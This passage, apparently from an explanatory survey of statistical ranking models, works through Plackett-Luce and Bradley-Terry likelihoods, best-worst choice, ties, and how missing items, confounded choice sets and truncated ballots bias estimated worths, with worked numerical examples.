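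Choices between pairs aren't enough to show that the noise is Gumbel. For a Thurstone model to give the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two noises must follow the logistic function, and Gumbel noise isn't the only kind that meets this condition. The simplest alternative is Gumbel noise with its sign reversed. Yellott also describes a distribution that R. G. Laha constructed in 1964, whose formula fills at least a page. He remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it, but it matches every Bradley-Terry prediction for pairs.

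These differences matter once there are three items. Suppose B, C and D have worths 3, 2 and 1. Under both Gumbel noise and its mirror image, B beats C with probability 3/5, B beats D with probability 3/4, and C beats D with probability 2/3. But when all three compete, B comes first with probability 0.500 under Gumbel noise and 0.532 under its mirror image. So even if Bradley-Terry fitted unlimited chess results perfectly, Plackett-Luce could still be wrong for contests among three or more players. Thurstone's normal model doesn't have this ambiguity, because only normal noise can reproduce all of its predictions for pairs.

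The result also depends on the noise being independent. If a judge's good mood adds the same random amount to every item's total, the order of the totals doesn't change, so we can't tell from any choices or rankings that the noise was correlated.

Gumbel noise is also the key to Yellott's argument about coffee, tea and milk. With k copies of every drink, the best cup of coffee has a total equal to coffee's utility plus the largest of k noises. For the choice probabilities to stay the same at all possible utilities, the largest of k noises must have the same distribution as a single noise, apart from a constant shift. Gumbel noise has this property because

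[exp(−exp(−x))]ᵏ = exp(−exp(−(x − ln k)))

so k copies add ln k to the best total for every drink, and the differences stay the same. Yellott proved that no other noise distribution behaves this way. If the noise has an upper limit, for instance, then with enough copies the best cup of each drink gets close to that limit, and the person almost always takes the drink with the highest utility.

This is a neat argument for Gumbel noise over normal noise, but it assumes that each cup's noise is independent. Ten cups of coffee from the same pot seem more likely to share most of their noise, and then normal noise could also leave the probabilities roughly unchanged.

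### Choosing the worst first

A person can also build a ranking from the bottom, by choosing the worst item, then the worst of those left, and so on. Luce proved in 1959 that the direction matters. If people take both their best and their worst choices from the same ranking, both kinds of choice can satisfy the axiom only when all items have equal worths. According to Lambrecht, the economist Gérard Debreu criticized the axiom for this inconsistency in 1960.

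Take B, C and D again, with worths 3, 2 and 1. Under Plackett-Luce, their probabilities of coming last are

P(D last) = P(B ≻ C ≻ D) + P(C ≻ B ≻ D) = 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12

P(C last) = P(B ≻ D ≻ C) + P(D ≻ B ≻ C) = 1/6 + 1/10 = 4/15

P(B last) = P(C ≻ D ≻ B) + P(D ≻ C ≻ B) = 1/12 + 1/15 = 3/20

When B, C and D are all on offer, the odds that D rather than C comes last are 7/12 divided by 4/15, or about 2.19. When only C and D are on offer, the odds are 2. Adding B therefore changes the odds, which violates IIA for worst choices. The discrepancy is larger for D and B, whose odds are 3.89 in the triple and 3 in the pair.

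de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, give a formula that gets worst-choice probabilities from best-choice probabilities for any number of items. For D in this example, it is

P(D last) = 1 − P(D beats B) − P(D beats C) + P(D beats both) = 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 + 1/6 = 7/12

To prove Luce's result, suppose worst choices also satisfy the axiom, with worths of their own. In a pair, one item comes last exactly as often as the other comes first, so the worths for worst choices must be proportional to 1/wᵢ, where wᵢ is item i's worth for best choices. For three items B, C and D, putting these worths into the formula gives w_B² = w_C × w_D after some algebra. Swapping the items gives two more equations of the same form, and all three can be true only if the worths are equal.

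Yellott traces this to the shape of the Gumbel distribution. If εᵢ is the noise for item i, then choosing the lowest of the totals uᵢ + εᵢ is the same as choosing the highest of −uᵢ − εᵢ. Worst choices therefore follow a Thurstone model with mirror-image noise. The Gumbel distribution's upper tail falls off more slowly than its lower tail, so its mirror image isn't Gumbel, and a model with the mirror-image noise can't satisfy the axiom. Normal noise is symmetrical, so Thurstone's normal model uses the same noise distribution for best and worst choices, but it doesn't satisfy the axiom for either.

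An analyst who uses Plackett-Luce therefore assumes that people choose from the top. In a talent show where judges eliminate the worst act each week, repeated choice from the bottom, with worths of 1/wᵢ, might be more natural. The table compares the two models for B, C and D.

| Order, best to worst | Chosen from the top | Chosen from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 0.333 | 0.327 |
| B, D, C | 0.167 | 0.205 |
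| C, B, D | 0.250 | 0.218 |
| C, D, B | 0.083 | 0.121 |
| D, B, C | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| D, C, B | 0.067 | 0.061 |

Both columns give the same probability for each pair. For example, B ranks above C with probability 0.6 in both. Yellott found by computer search that, for three items, the two models' probabilities for any order never differ by more than 0.05, a difference he considered practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That was fair for a psychology laboratory in 1980, but about a thousand rankings from each model would usually distinguish these two columns.

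Yellott had already suggested a way to keep the axiom for both best and worst choices. When people look for the worst item, they might reverse the utilities but not the noise, choosing the item with the highest value of −uᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is still Gumbel noise. Worst choices then satisfy the axiom with worths of 1/wᵢ, and D is the worst of the three with probability 6/11 instead of 7/12.

The drawback is that best and worst choices no longer come from a single ranking. If the noise is drawn independently for each question, a person asked for the best and the worst of B, C and D will name the same item for both 3/11 of the time. This might be acceptable for two experiments on different days, but it makes no sense when a person answers both questions together.

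### Best-worst choice

Many surveys use best-worst choice, in which people pick the best and the worst item from a set. This gives more information than a single choice, without asking people to order the items in the middle. Doignon's *On the best-worst choice model of Marley and Louviere* credits the method to Jordan Louviere and cites a 1992 paper by Finn and Louviere.

According to de Palma and Kilani, most software for these surveys uses a model called MaxDiff. In their description, people choose the best item from the whole set using the ordinary worths wᵢ, then the worst of the remaining items using worths of 1/wᵢ. For the four wines, the probability of choosing A as best and D as worst is 4/10 × 6/11 = 0.218.

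De Palma and Kilani show that if both answers come from the same Plackett-Luce ranking, the probability of choosing A as best and D as worst is instead A's chance of coming first multiplied by D's chance of coming last among B, C and D, or 4/10 × 7/12 = 0.233. They also prove that this holds for one kind of correlated Gumbel noise. With three items the two models agree, because only two items remain after the best is chosen, so a survey needs sets of at least four items to distinguish them. De Palma and Kilani propose testing their models against MaxDiff on real data.

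People could also build a ranking from both ends. *Models of best–worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)* develops models in which they make repeated best or worst choices. For instance, they might pick the best of the four wines, then the worst, then the better of the remaining two. With the MaxDiff probabilities, the order A, B, C, D has probability 4/10 × 6/11 × 3/5 = 0.131, compared with 0.133 under Plackett-Luce. The order A, B, D, C has probability 4/10 × 3/11 × 3/4 = 0.082, nearly a quarter higher than the 0.067 under Plackett-Luce.

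## How is a ranking with missing items scored?

We score a record by its likelihood, which is its probability under a given set of worths. Fitting a model usually means finding the worths that make this likelihood largest. When a record has gaps, its likelihood is the total probability of all the complete rankings that agree with it. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, calls this the censored data approach. It assumes that each person has a complete ranking but we see only part of it, and that the reason for the gaps has nothing to do with the ranking.

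Adding up the probabilities of complete rankings one by one quickly becomes impossible, since a race with 43 drivers has about 6 × 10⁵² possible finishing orders. But under Plackett-Luce, most of these sums reduce to a short product.

### Deleting items

If we delete some items from a Plackett-Luce ranking, the remaining items follow a Plackett-Luce ranking with the same worths. We already saw an intuitive reason for this using arrival times, and we can also prove it with simple algebra.

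Suppose people rank items 1 to m together with an extra item x, and we then cross out x. Let v be the worth of x, W the total worth of the other items, and p the Plackett-Luce probability of the order 1, 2, …, m when x is not offered. We need to show that this order also has probability p after we cross out x.

The order can arise in two ways. Either x comes first, with probability v/(W + v), and the others follow in the right order with probability p. Or item 1 comes first, with probability w₁/(W + v), and items 2 to m follow in order with x somewhere among them. If we have already proved the result for shorter rankings, x makes no difference to the order of items 2 to m, which therefore has its usual probability. Since p is w₁/W times that probability, the probability is pW/w₁. The total is

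v/(W + v) × p + w₁/(W + v) × pW/w₁ = p × (v + W)/(W + v) = p

The result is true when m = 1, because a single item can have only one order. It therefore holds for m = 2, then m = 3, and so on. To delete several items, we repeat the argument for each one. When only two items remain, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

For example, if A, B, C and D have worths 4, 3, 2 and 1 and A is deleted, the order B, C, D can come from four complete rankings, with A in first, second, third or last place. Their probabilities are 0.133, 0.114, 0.069 and 0.017, which add up to 1/3. The Plackett-Luce formula for B, C and D alone gives 3/6 × 2/3, which is also 1/3.

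Mallows' pair-by-pair version lacks this property. The models in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* also lack it, except in the special case where they reduce to Plackett-Luce.

### Choices, subset rankings and top-k rankings

The table gives the likelihood of each basic kind of record for the same four items.

| Kind | Record | Likelihood | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | A beats B | 4/7 | 0.571 |
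| Groupwise choice | a taster picks C from B, C and D | 2/6 | 0.333 |
| Complete ranking | B, A, C, D | 3/10 × 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.114 |
| Subset ranking | C, B, D, with only these three on offer | 2/6 × 3/4 | 0.250 |
| Top-k ranking | A first and C second out of all four | 4/10 × 2/6 | 0.133 |

As in a complete ranking, each factor is the picked item's worth divided by the total worth of the items still available. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) notes that this formula also gives the probability that an item is the favourite in any subset, even when the favourite is read off a longer Plackett-Luce ranking. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) uses the formula for groupwise choices and mentions peer review and consumer surveys as sources of such data.

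The likelihood of a subset ranking leaves out the items that were not on offer. The likelihood of a top-k ranking has only k factors, but the unranked items stay in every denominator. It stops at k because the remaining items can come in any order, and the probabilities of all their orders add up to 1. If a judge sees 20 of 100 entries and names the best three in order, both rules apply, so the likelihood has three factors and their denominators include only entries the judge saw.

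The difference can be large. If only A and B are on offer, "A above B" has probability 4/7, or 0.571. If A and B take the first two places out of four, in that order, the probability is 4/10 × 3/6 = 0.2.

Using the wrong formula distorts the worths. Suppose many voters each name their top two out of the four, and an analyst enters these as subset rankings of two items. Voters name A then D with probability 4/10 × 1/6, and D then A with probability 1/10 × 4/9. The analyst would estimate the odds of A over D as 3 to 2, when they are really 4 to 1, because D reaches the top two only when it does unusually well and the estimate leaves out all the ballots on which it didn't.

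The same calculation for every pair gives estimated worths proportional to 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and 1/9. These fit the misread pairs perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the mistake. The opposite error is to treat absent items as losers, which would make a NASCAR driver who missed most of the season look much worse than they were.

### Combining different records

If the records are independent, their joint likelihood is the product of their separate likelihoods. Pairs, subsets and complete rankings can be combined this way because, under deletion, an item has the same worth in all of them. With worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the product for the five records in the table is about 0.00073. With equal worths for all four items, it is about 0.000096, so the records are 7.5 times as likely under the unequal worths.

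A single dataset often mixes several kinds of record. Marden gives the example of the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election, which had five candidates. In it, 5,738 voters ranked all five, 2,108 ranked only their first three, 2,462 ranked only their first two, and 5,141 named only a favourite. Each ballot contributes four factors to the likelihood in the first group, three in the second, two in the third and one in the last.

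The Plackett-Luce model can handle both subset and top-k rankings, but software often accepts only one kind. In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared six packages. PlackettLuce and choix accepted only subset rankings, while PLMIX, ROlogit and mixedMem accepted only top-k rankings. The sixth, hyper2, accepted both but required users to write out the likelihood of each observation. It took 36 seconds to fit the NASCAR data, compared with 0.2 seconds for PlackettLuce.

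Analysts can get around this by splitting each record into successive choices. The top-k ranking in the table becomes a choice of A from all four items, then a choice of C from B, C and D. Turner and colleagues explain how to turn such choices into counts and fit them with general statistical software. This works for any mixture of the kinds of record in the table, but it can be slow because each choice needs a row of data for every available item.

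### Blocks of items in unknown order

Some records sort items into blocks without ordering the items inside them. For example, a recommendation website may know which items a visitor clicked on, but not which of those the visitor liked best. If A and B, in unknown order, rank above C and D, two orders are possible for the top two places, and the likelihood is

4/10 × 3/6 + 3/10 × 4/7 = 0.371

C and D need no factors of their own, since either order is allowed.

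With several blocks, we can score each block separately and multiply the results. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows that each factor is the probability that everything in one block ranks above everything in the lower blocks. Marden describes a survey that asked people to pick the three most desirable of 13 qualities in a child and the best of those, then the three least desirable and the worst of those. This gives blocks of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1 qualities. Each person's answers are compatible with 2 × 5,040 × 2 = 20,160 complete rankings, but scoring the blocks separately means adding up only 5,040 orders for the middle block and two for each block of two.

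Large blocks are still a problem, because 20 items have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders. Ma and colleagues avoid listing them by using the random utility form of the model. Their formula is easiest to derive from arrival times. Let L be the total worth of the lower blocks, and let t be the time when the first of their items arrives. Then u = exp(−Lt) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An item of worth w has arrived before time t with probability 1 − exp(−wt), which equals 1 − u^(w/L). Given t, the items in the upper block arrive independently, so

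P(block above the rest) = ∫ (product of 1 − u^(w/L) over the items in the block) du

with u running from 0 to 1. For A and B above C and D, L is 3, and the integral is

∫ (1 − u^(4/3)) × (1 − u) du = 1 − 3/7 − 1/2 + 3/10 = 0.371

A computer can approximate this integral quickly for large blocks. For a fixed error, the work of computing the likelihood and its gradient grows roughly with the cube of the block's size, rather than with the number of ways to order its items.

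### General partial orders

A partial order is a set of comparisons that leaves some pairs undecided and contains no cycles. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) obtains partial orders by testing computer programs. One program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Suppose the first program passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first ranks above the third, but the second is not comparable with either.

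*Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) defines the likelihood of a partial order as the sum of the probabilities of all complete rankings compatible with it, called its linear extensions. If we know only that the first of the three programs ranks above the third, there are three such rankings, because the second program can take any position. By the deletion result, their probabilities add up to the Bradley-Terry probability that the first program beats the third.

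Multiplying the probabilities of the known pairs generally gives the wrong answer when pairs share an item. For three equally good items, the chance that the first beats both others is 1/3, but multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The product is too low because if the first item beats the second, it probably ranks high and is therefore more likely to beat the third.

The exact sum can take a very long time to compute. With equal worths, every complete ranking of n items has probability 1/n!, so the likelihood is the number of compatible rankings divided by n!. Any fast way to calculate the likelihood would therefore also count compatible rankings quickly. That counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve a huge range of other counting problems that seem intractable. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* puts the practical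 limit for counting at about 40 items.

We can save work by grouping rankings that have the same items left to place. Let H(R) be the probability that the items in a set R come out in an allowed order. Yamashita and colleagues use the recurrence

H(R) = sum over items i that may come next of [wᵢ / (total worth of R)] × H(R without i)

starting from H = 1 for the empty set. The denominator includes every remaining item, even those that may not come next, because the model could have picked one of them and broken the partial order. For A above B and C above D, the first choice must be A or C, so

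H({A, B, C, D}) = 4/10 × H({B, C, D}) + 2/10 × H({A, B, D})

In the first term, the only remaining condition is that C ranks above D, which has probability 2/3. In the second, the only remaining condition is that A ranks above B, which has probability 4/7. The total is 0.381.

The recurrence calculates H only once for each set of remaining items. Even so, n items have 2ⁿ subsets, and *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) gives a worst-case cost that grows like n × 2ⁿ. Some structures are much cheaper:

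- **Items without comparisons.** They can be deleted without changing the likelihood.
- **Separate groups.** If no comparison links two groups of items, their likelihoods multiply, because their arrival times are independent. In the last example, 4/7 × 2/3 is also 0.381. Marden describes a study in which people ranked eight soft drinks in two separate groups of four, which can be scored in the same way.
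- **Groups in sequence.** If everything in one group ranks above everything in the next, each group needs only its own recurrence, with the lower groups' worth added to the denominators. Twenty items in four blocks of five have more than 200 million compatible rankings, but the recurrence needs only 125 sets of remaining items.
- **Nearly complete rankings.** If few items are undecided at any point, few sets of remaining items can occur. A complete ranking of n items has only n + 1.

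The general method can also be fast enough to use when there are few items. Yamashita and colleagues used it to train language models on groups of eight programs, and it added less than 0.1% to the time for each training step. They skipped any group that needed a recurrence over more than 16 items at once.

For larger problems, Liu and colleagues sample compatible rankings instead of adding up the probabilities of all of them. Sampling with the correct probabilities is difficult. Suppose we know only that D ranks above B, and we want a random ranking of B, C and D. One method orders C and D first, then inserts B somewhere below D. The table compares this method's probabilities with the correct ones.

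| Ranking | Correct probability | Insertion method |
|---|---|---|
| D, B, C | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| D, C, B | 4/15 | 2/15 |
| C, D, B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The method orders C and D before considering that D beat B, which is a sign that D did well. Liu and colleagues correct this by rejecting some of the proposed rankings, so that each appears with the right frequency in the long run. In their experiments on artificial data, another sampler based on random utilities performed better.

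### Two meanings of a tie

Marden mentions a committee of 13 people who ranked candidates for a city board. One member put four candidates in joint first place, four in joint second and one last. The member may have preferred some of the first four to others without saying so, or may have considered them equal, and these two readings need different likelihoods.

If tied items have an order that we don't know, we treat them as a block and add up the probabilities of their possible orders. Turner and colleagues note that ROlogit does this. A tie between the only two items on offer then provides no information about their worths. If A and B tie, the two possible orders have probabilities 4/7 and 3/7, which add up to 1, as they would for any other worths.

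*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the log-probabilities of the possible orders. For two items, this counts a tie as half a win for each. A tie between A and B contributes √(4/7 × 3/7) = 0.495 to the likelihood. This contribution is largest, at 0.5, when the worths are equal, so a tie now suggests that the two items are close in worth.

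If a tie is a real outcome, such as a drawn football match, the model should give it a probability. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend a model for pairs that Davidson published in 1970. In Davidson's model, the three possible results have probabilities in the proportions

i wins : j wins : tie = wᵢ : wⱼ : δ√(wᵢwⱼ)

where δ controls how common ties are. Two equal items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), and ties become less likely as the worths move apart. When there is no tie, i wins with the usual Bradley-Terry probability.

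With three items, the Davidson-Luce model uses the same expression for each two-way tie, and δ₃(wᵢwⱼwₖ)^(1/3) for a three-way tie, where δ₃ is a separate constant. A tie among t items has the same form, with the product of their worths raised to the power 1/t. For rankings, the formula applies at each stage to the items not yet placed. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra, 2026) writes this out. Allowing large ties requires a lot of computation, because r items have 2ʳ − 1 possible sets of joint winners.

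Firth and colleagues say their model is compatible with Luce's axiom, whereas Wurth and colleagues say that a tie parameter breaks IIA. Both are right because they refer to different probabilities. Among outright wins, the odds of A over D for first place are 4 to 1 in every choice set that contains both, as IIA requires. But the probability that A ranks above D can depend on which other items are in the set.

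For instance, suppose δ is 1 for two-way ties and three-way ties never happen. The table shows the effect of adding C to A and D.

| Result | A and D only | A, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| A above D | 0.571 | 0.602 |
| A and D tie | 0.286 | 0.194 |
| D above A | 0.143 | 0.204 |

Adding C lowers the odds that A ranks above D from 4 to about 2.95, ignoring ties between the two. D can now also finish ahead of A by tying with C for first, which leaves A last. The deletion result no longer holds, so the same worths and δ mean different things in rankings of different lengths.

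Other models of ties avoid this problem. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* gives each item its own biased coin and ranks items by how many flips they need to get a first head. Items tie if they need the same number of flips. If A's coin lands heads half the time and D's one time in five, A wins with probability 2/3, D wins with probability 1/6, and they tie with probability 1/6. Adding C doesn't change these probabilities, because C's flips don't affect those of A and D. A is also four times as likely as D to take outright first place in every choice set that contains both.

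The drawback is that the coins determine both who wins and how often ties occur. Two equal items tie a third of the time if their coins land heads half the time, but about 5% of the time if their coins land heads 10% of the time. Strong items therefore tie with each other more often than weak ones do, which may not suit the contest. In the Davidson-Luce model, two equal items compared on their own tie equally often whether strong or weak.

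## When can the reason that items are missing be ignored?

To calculate the likelihood of a ranking with missing items, we need to know why they are missing. Suppose B, C and D have worths 3, 2 and 1, and a judge's ranking is "C, D". B has the highest worth but is missing. The likelihood differs depending on whether B was not on offer, the judge left it off because they liked it least, or the judge had never heard of it.

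| Why B is missing | Likelihood of "C, D" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B was not on offer | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| The judge considered B and liked it least | 2/6 × 1/4 | 0.083 |
| Only half of all judges know B, and each names the best two they know | 1/2 × 0.083 + 1/2 × 0.667 | 0.375 |

The first is the likelihood of a subset ranking, and the second is the likelihood of a top-k ranking. The third averages them, because a judge who doesn't know B ranks the others as if B weren't available. Confusing the first two distorts the worths, so an analyst needs a list of the items that the judge could have ranked but didn't for each ranking. *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND* (2018) includes such a list in its version of the Plackett-Luce formula.

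### Items the judge doesn't know

Suppose items B, C and D have worths 3, 2 and 1, each judge names only a favourite, and half the judges don't know B. Then B gets 1/4 of the choices, C gets 1/2 and D gets 1/4. An analyst who assumes that every judge considered all three items will estimate B's worth as half of C's, when it is one and a half times C's. More data of this kind won't reveal the mistake, because worths of 1, 2 and 1 would produce the same shares if every judge knew all three items.

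*When the Universe is Too Big* (Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues, 2024) examines whether longer lists solve this problem. In its model, each item comes to mind independently with its own probability, and the judge then ranks the best k of these by repeated choice. The paper proves that no number of rankings can determine these probabilities, even if we know the worths. For example, five equally good items will each come first a fifth of the time whether each has a 90% or a 1% chance of coming to mind, because the model discards judges who think of too few items to fill the list.

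The rankings do set some limits on how often each item comes to mind. If one item has a higher worth than another but appears in the top places less often, it must come to mind less often. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues applied this to a survey of about 2,900 Americans, who named the three states they thought had contributed most to US history. The same people rated ten randomly selected states, which gave estimates of worth that didn't depend on memory. Assuming that people thought of at least 15 states on average and that both questions measure the same worths, Massachusetts and Virginia each came to mind for at least 59% of people, and Missouri for at most 11%. When possible, it is simpler to ask judges which items they know and treat the others as not on offer.

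### The usual assumption

The probability of a record has two parts:

P(items compared, and result) = P(items compared) × P(result, given the items compared)

Analysts usually ignore how the items were chosen for comparison and model only the outcomes, using the Plackett-Luce formula. This works if, given the worths, the choice of items is independent of the outcome. Fang and colleagues describe a stricter assumption, that the choice of items doesn't depend on their worths at all. They warn that in real networks the comparisons and their outcomes may be linked, and then an analyst has to model both together.

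The stricter version isn't necessary for estimating worths. A chess league may put strong players in one division and weak players in another, but each game can still follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Ignoring how players were assigned to divisions then loses some information, since a place in the top division suggests a strong player, but it doesn't bias the estimates. Organisers can also pair players according to their earlier results, as long as those results don't affect the outcome of the next game.

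The assumption fails if whoever selects the comparisons knows something about the outcome beyond what the worths predict. If a NASCAR driver enters only races on tracks that suit them, their results will overstate how well they would do on an average track.

### When the finishing places decide what we see

The assumption also fails if the record includes only certain places. Suppose B, C and D race repeatedly, and a newspaper prints only the first two finishers. B finishes first and C second with probability 1/3, and C finishes first and B second with probability 1/4. An analyst who treats each report as a race between a random pair will estimate the odds of B beating C as 1.33 instead of 1.5. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of places.

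| Places recorded | B over C | C over D | B over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| First and third | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Second and third | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Two places picked at random | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

Recording the top two makes the items look more alike, just as misreading top-two ballots as subset rankings did. Recording the first and last exaggerates the differences between them. Recording the last two causes no such distortion under Plackett-Luce, because once we know which item came first, the other two are ordered as in an ordinary paired comparison.

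Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, call this kind of process rank-dependent coarsening. In their model, a random process selects which places in a complete ranking to reveal, regardless of which items occupy them. Top-k rankings are the special case in which the process always selects the first k places. For their main results, they assume that the complete rankings follow Plackett-Luce and that each record reveals two places.

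The bias can be severe. In their example with worths of 14, 5 and 1, recording only the top two reduces the second item's odds over the third from 5 to 1.27. They therefore ask only whether a method that ignores the coarsening can put the items in the right order. They prove that under Plackett-Luce, whichever of two items has the higher worth wins more than half of their recorded meetings, whatever places the process selects. Every row of the table above shows this, with B ahead of C and C ahead of D.

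This result depends on the Plackett-Luce model. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give a counterexample in which one item comes first 80% of the time and last otherwise. If we record only second and third place, the item appears only when it comes last, so it loses every comparison we see it in.

A method is consistent in their sense if, with enough data, it almost certainly finds the correct order. They proved this for two methods:

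- **Copeland's method** ranks items by how many rivals they beat more than half the time.
- **The feedback arc set method** looks for the order that the recorded comparisons contradict least.

Experiments suggested that fitting a Bradley-Terry model was consistent too, but this had not been proved. In simulations with three to seven items, Bradley-Terry did slightly better than the other methods, while the feedback arc set method was visibly worse despite its guarantee of consistency. That guarantee applies to unlimited data and gives little indication of which method works best on a small sample. Neighbouring places were the hardest to learn from.

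The results changed when they generated rankings from a different model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it orders differently from a central ranking. Bradley-Terry then did noticeably worse, and Copeland's method did much better than all the others. They also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, keeping one pair from each person's ranking. Every method came closer to the order it found from the full data when the pairs came from random places in the rankings than when they came from fixed places.

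These findings are reassuring for someone who needs only an order and doesn't know how the gaps arose. An analyst who knows that the record shows the top two is better off using the top-k likelihood, which also recovers the worths. But if the gaps depend on the items themselves, even the order can be wrong. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues imagine a process that deletes one particular item unless it comes last, which makes that item look terrible however good it is.

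### When people see options that suit them

An online shop usually leaves products out because it expects the customer not to want them. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) shows that this problem, called choice-set confounding, can make IIA appear to fail even if every customer obeys it.

In their example, a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 1/4 of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog 3/4 of the time. Nobody wants a fish, so adding one to the choice set changes nobody's preferences. But cat people see a fish among their options 1/4 of the time, and dog people 3/4 of the time.

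| Choice set | Share who are dog people | Share choosing a dog | Share if everyone saw this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Cat, dog, fish | 9/10 | 0.7 | 0.625 |

The odds of choosing a dog over a cat appear to rise from 1 to 2.33 when a fish is available, because the larger set is mostly shown to dog people. This also violates regularity, since adding an option makes another more popular. Differences between people can't cause a regularity violation if choice sets are independent of preferences. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when choice sets depend on the person, any pattern of choice probabilities can arise from people who each obey IIA. The problem disappears if the choice sets don't depend on the person or everyone has the same preferences.

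Tomlinson and colleagues argue that confounding explains the IIA violations in two well-known surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. The researchers who prepared the data had worked out each person's options from their circumstances. For example, they counted walking as an option only for journeys under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. Tomlinson and colleagues compared ordinary models with models in which an item's utility can depend on the other options. The more flexible models fitted significantly better at first, but not once people's characteristics were accounted for (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping). This supports their explanation, although the result for work is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that the other options may still have some real effect.

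They propose several corrections:

- **Weighting** gives each choice a weight of one divided by the probability that this person would see this choice set. Among people who see only a cat and a dog, cat people get a weight of 4/3 and dog people a weight of 4. This restores the population's one-to-three balance, and the share choosing a dog becomes 0.625. The method needs data on whatever determined the choice sets, and every person must have some chance of seeing every set.
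- **Regression** includes people's characteristics in the utilities. It can recover individual preferences, but only if those characteristics fully explain how preferences differ and the model has the right form.
- **Doubly robust estimation** combines the two and works if the conditions for either one hold, though its estimates are noisier.
- **Clustering** needs no personal data. It groups people who saw similar options and fits a separate model to each group, so it can make predictions only for people already in the data.

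In simulations with 20 items, stronger confounding made ordinary models better at predicting new choices from similarly confounded data, but worse at predicting choices from random sets. A model tested on held-back data from the same website can therefore appear more accurate while becoming less reliable for new choice sets.

Tomlinson and colleagues also applied weighting to hotel bookings on Expedia, which made the estimated effect of high prices in deterring customers much smaller. This makes sense if the site had already selected hotels that suited each customer, so that the hotels differed mainly in price. But they had no bookings from random lists of hotels to check the result against, and some effects of the other options remained after weighting. They tested clustering on purchases from an online shop, and separate models for each cluster fitted much better than models for random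 groups of customers.

### Short ballots

Candidates can be missing from ranked ballots for several reasons at once. In New York City's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor, voters could rank up to five of the eleven candidates. *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries* (Hutchinson and Mohamud, 2025), a study for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, reports that 78% of voters ranked at least two candidates and 48% ranked five. In a poll after the election, 87% of those who ranked only one said they liked no other candidate. This supports using the top-k likelihood for most ballots that rank one candidate, although some of those voters may not have known much about the other candidates.

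Voters who listed five names might have ranked more without the limit. The top-k likelihood still applies if they listed their true favourites in order. But *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (Dickerson, Martin and McCune, 2023) points out that a limit may lead voters to replace a favourite with a less preferred candidate who has a better chance of winning. The likelihood is then wrong, because it assumes that the missing favourite ranks below every listed candidate.

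Voters who stop early may do so because they care little for the remaining candidates. Awadelkarim and Ugander (2024), in *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders*, model this by treating "stop" as an extra item. Let s be the worth of stopping and R the total worth of the candidates not yet listed. The probability that the voter lists candidate i next is

wᵢ / (R + s) = R / (R + s) × wᵢ / R

The first factor on the right is the probability of continuing, and the second is the ordinary Plackett-Luce factor. So even if voters are more likely to stop when the remaining candidates are weak, the ordinary top-k likelihood still gives the right worths with enough data, though it leaves the information in the decision to stop unused. This remains true if the worth of stopping changes from one rank to the next.

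Ignoring the reason causes trouble when voters who rank few candidates have different preferences from those who rank many. Hutchinson and Mohamud found that in districts where more voters put Andrew Cuomo first, far fewer voters ranked several candidates. If Cuomo's supporters did stop sooner, the lower places on the ballots mostly show the preferences of other candidates' supporters. A single set of worths would then misrepresent how Cuomo's supporters would have ranked the remaining candidates.

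Awadelkarim and Ugander tested several ways of modelling list length on ballots and school applications from San Francisco. A stop item with a fixed worth gave the worst fit to held-back data. For elections, the best-fitting model let the worths of both the candidates and the stop item vary by place, but it produced full-length ballots when used to simulate an election. Models that drew the length separately reproduced the real lengths more reliably, so the best choice depends on whether an analyst wants to score ballots or simulate them.

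Some analysts avoid the problem by using only complete ballots. *An autocomplete model for elections* (2026) reports that only about 11.6% of the ballots in its main dataset were complete. Discarding the incomplete ballots is safe only if people who rank every candidate have the same preferences as people who don't.

Another common approach, used by election offices, is to treat all unranked candidates as tied for last. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) objects that when candidates earn points for their places, this penalises those whom voters left unranked. It instead compares two candidates using only the records that include both. That is sensible if candidates are missing by accident, but on short ballots it would repeat the newspaper's mistake, by ignoring every ballot that lists only one of the two.

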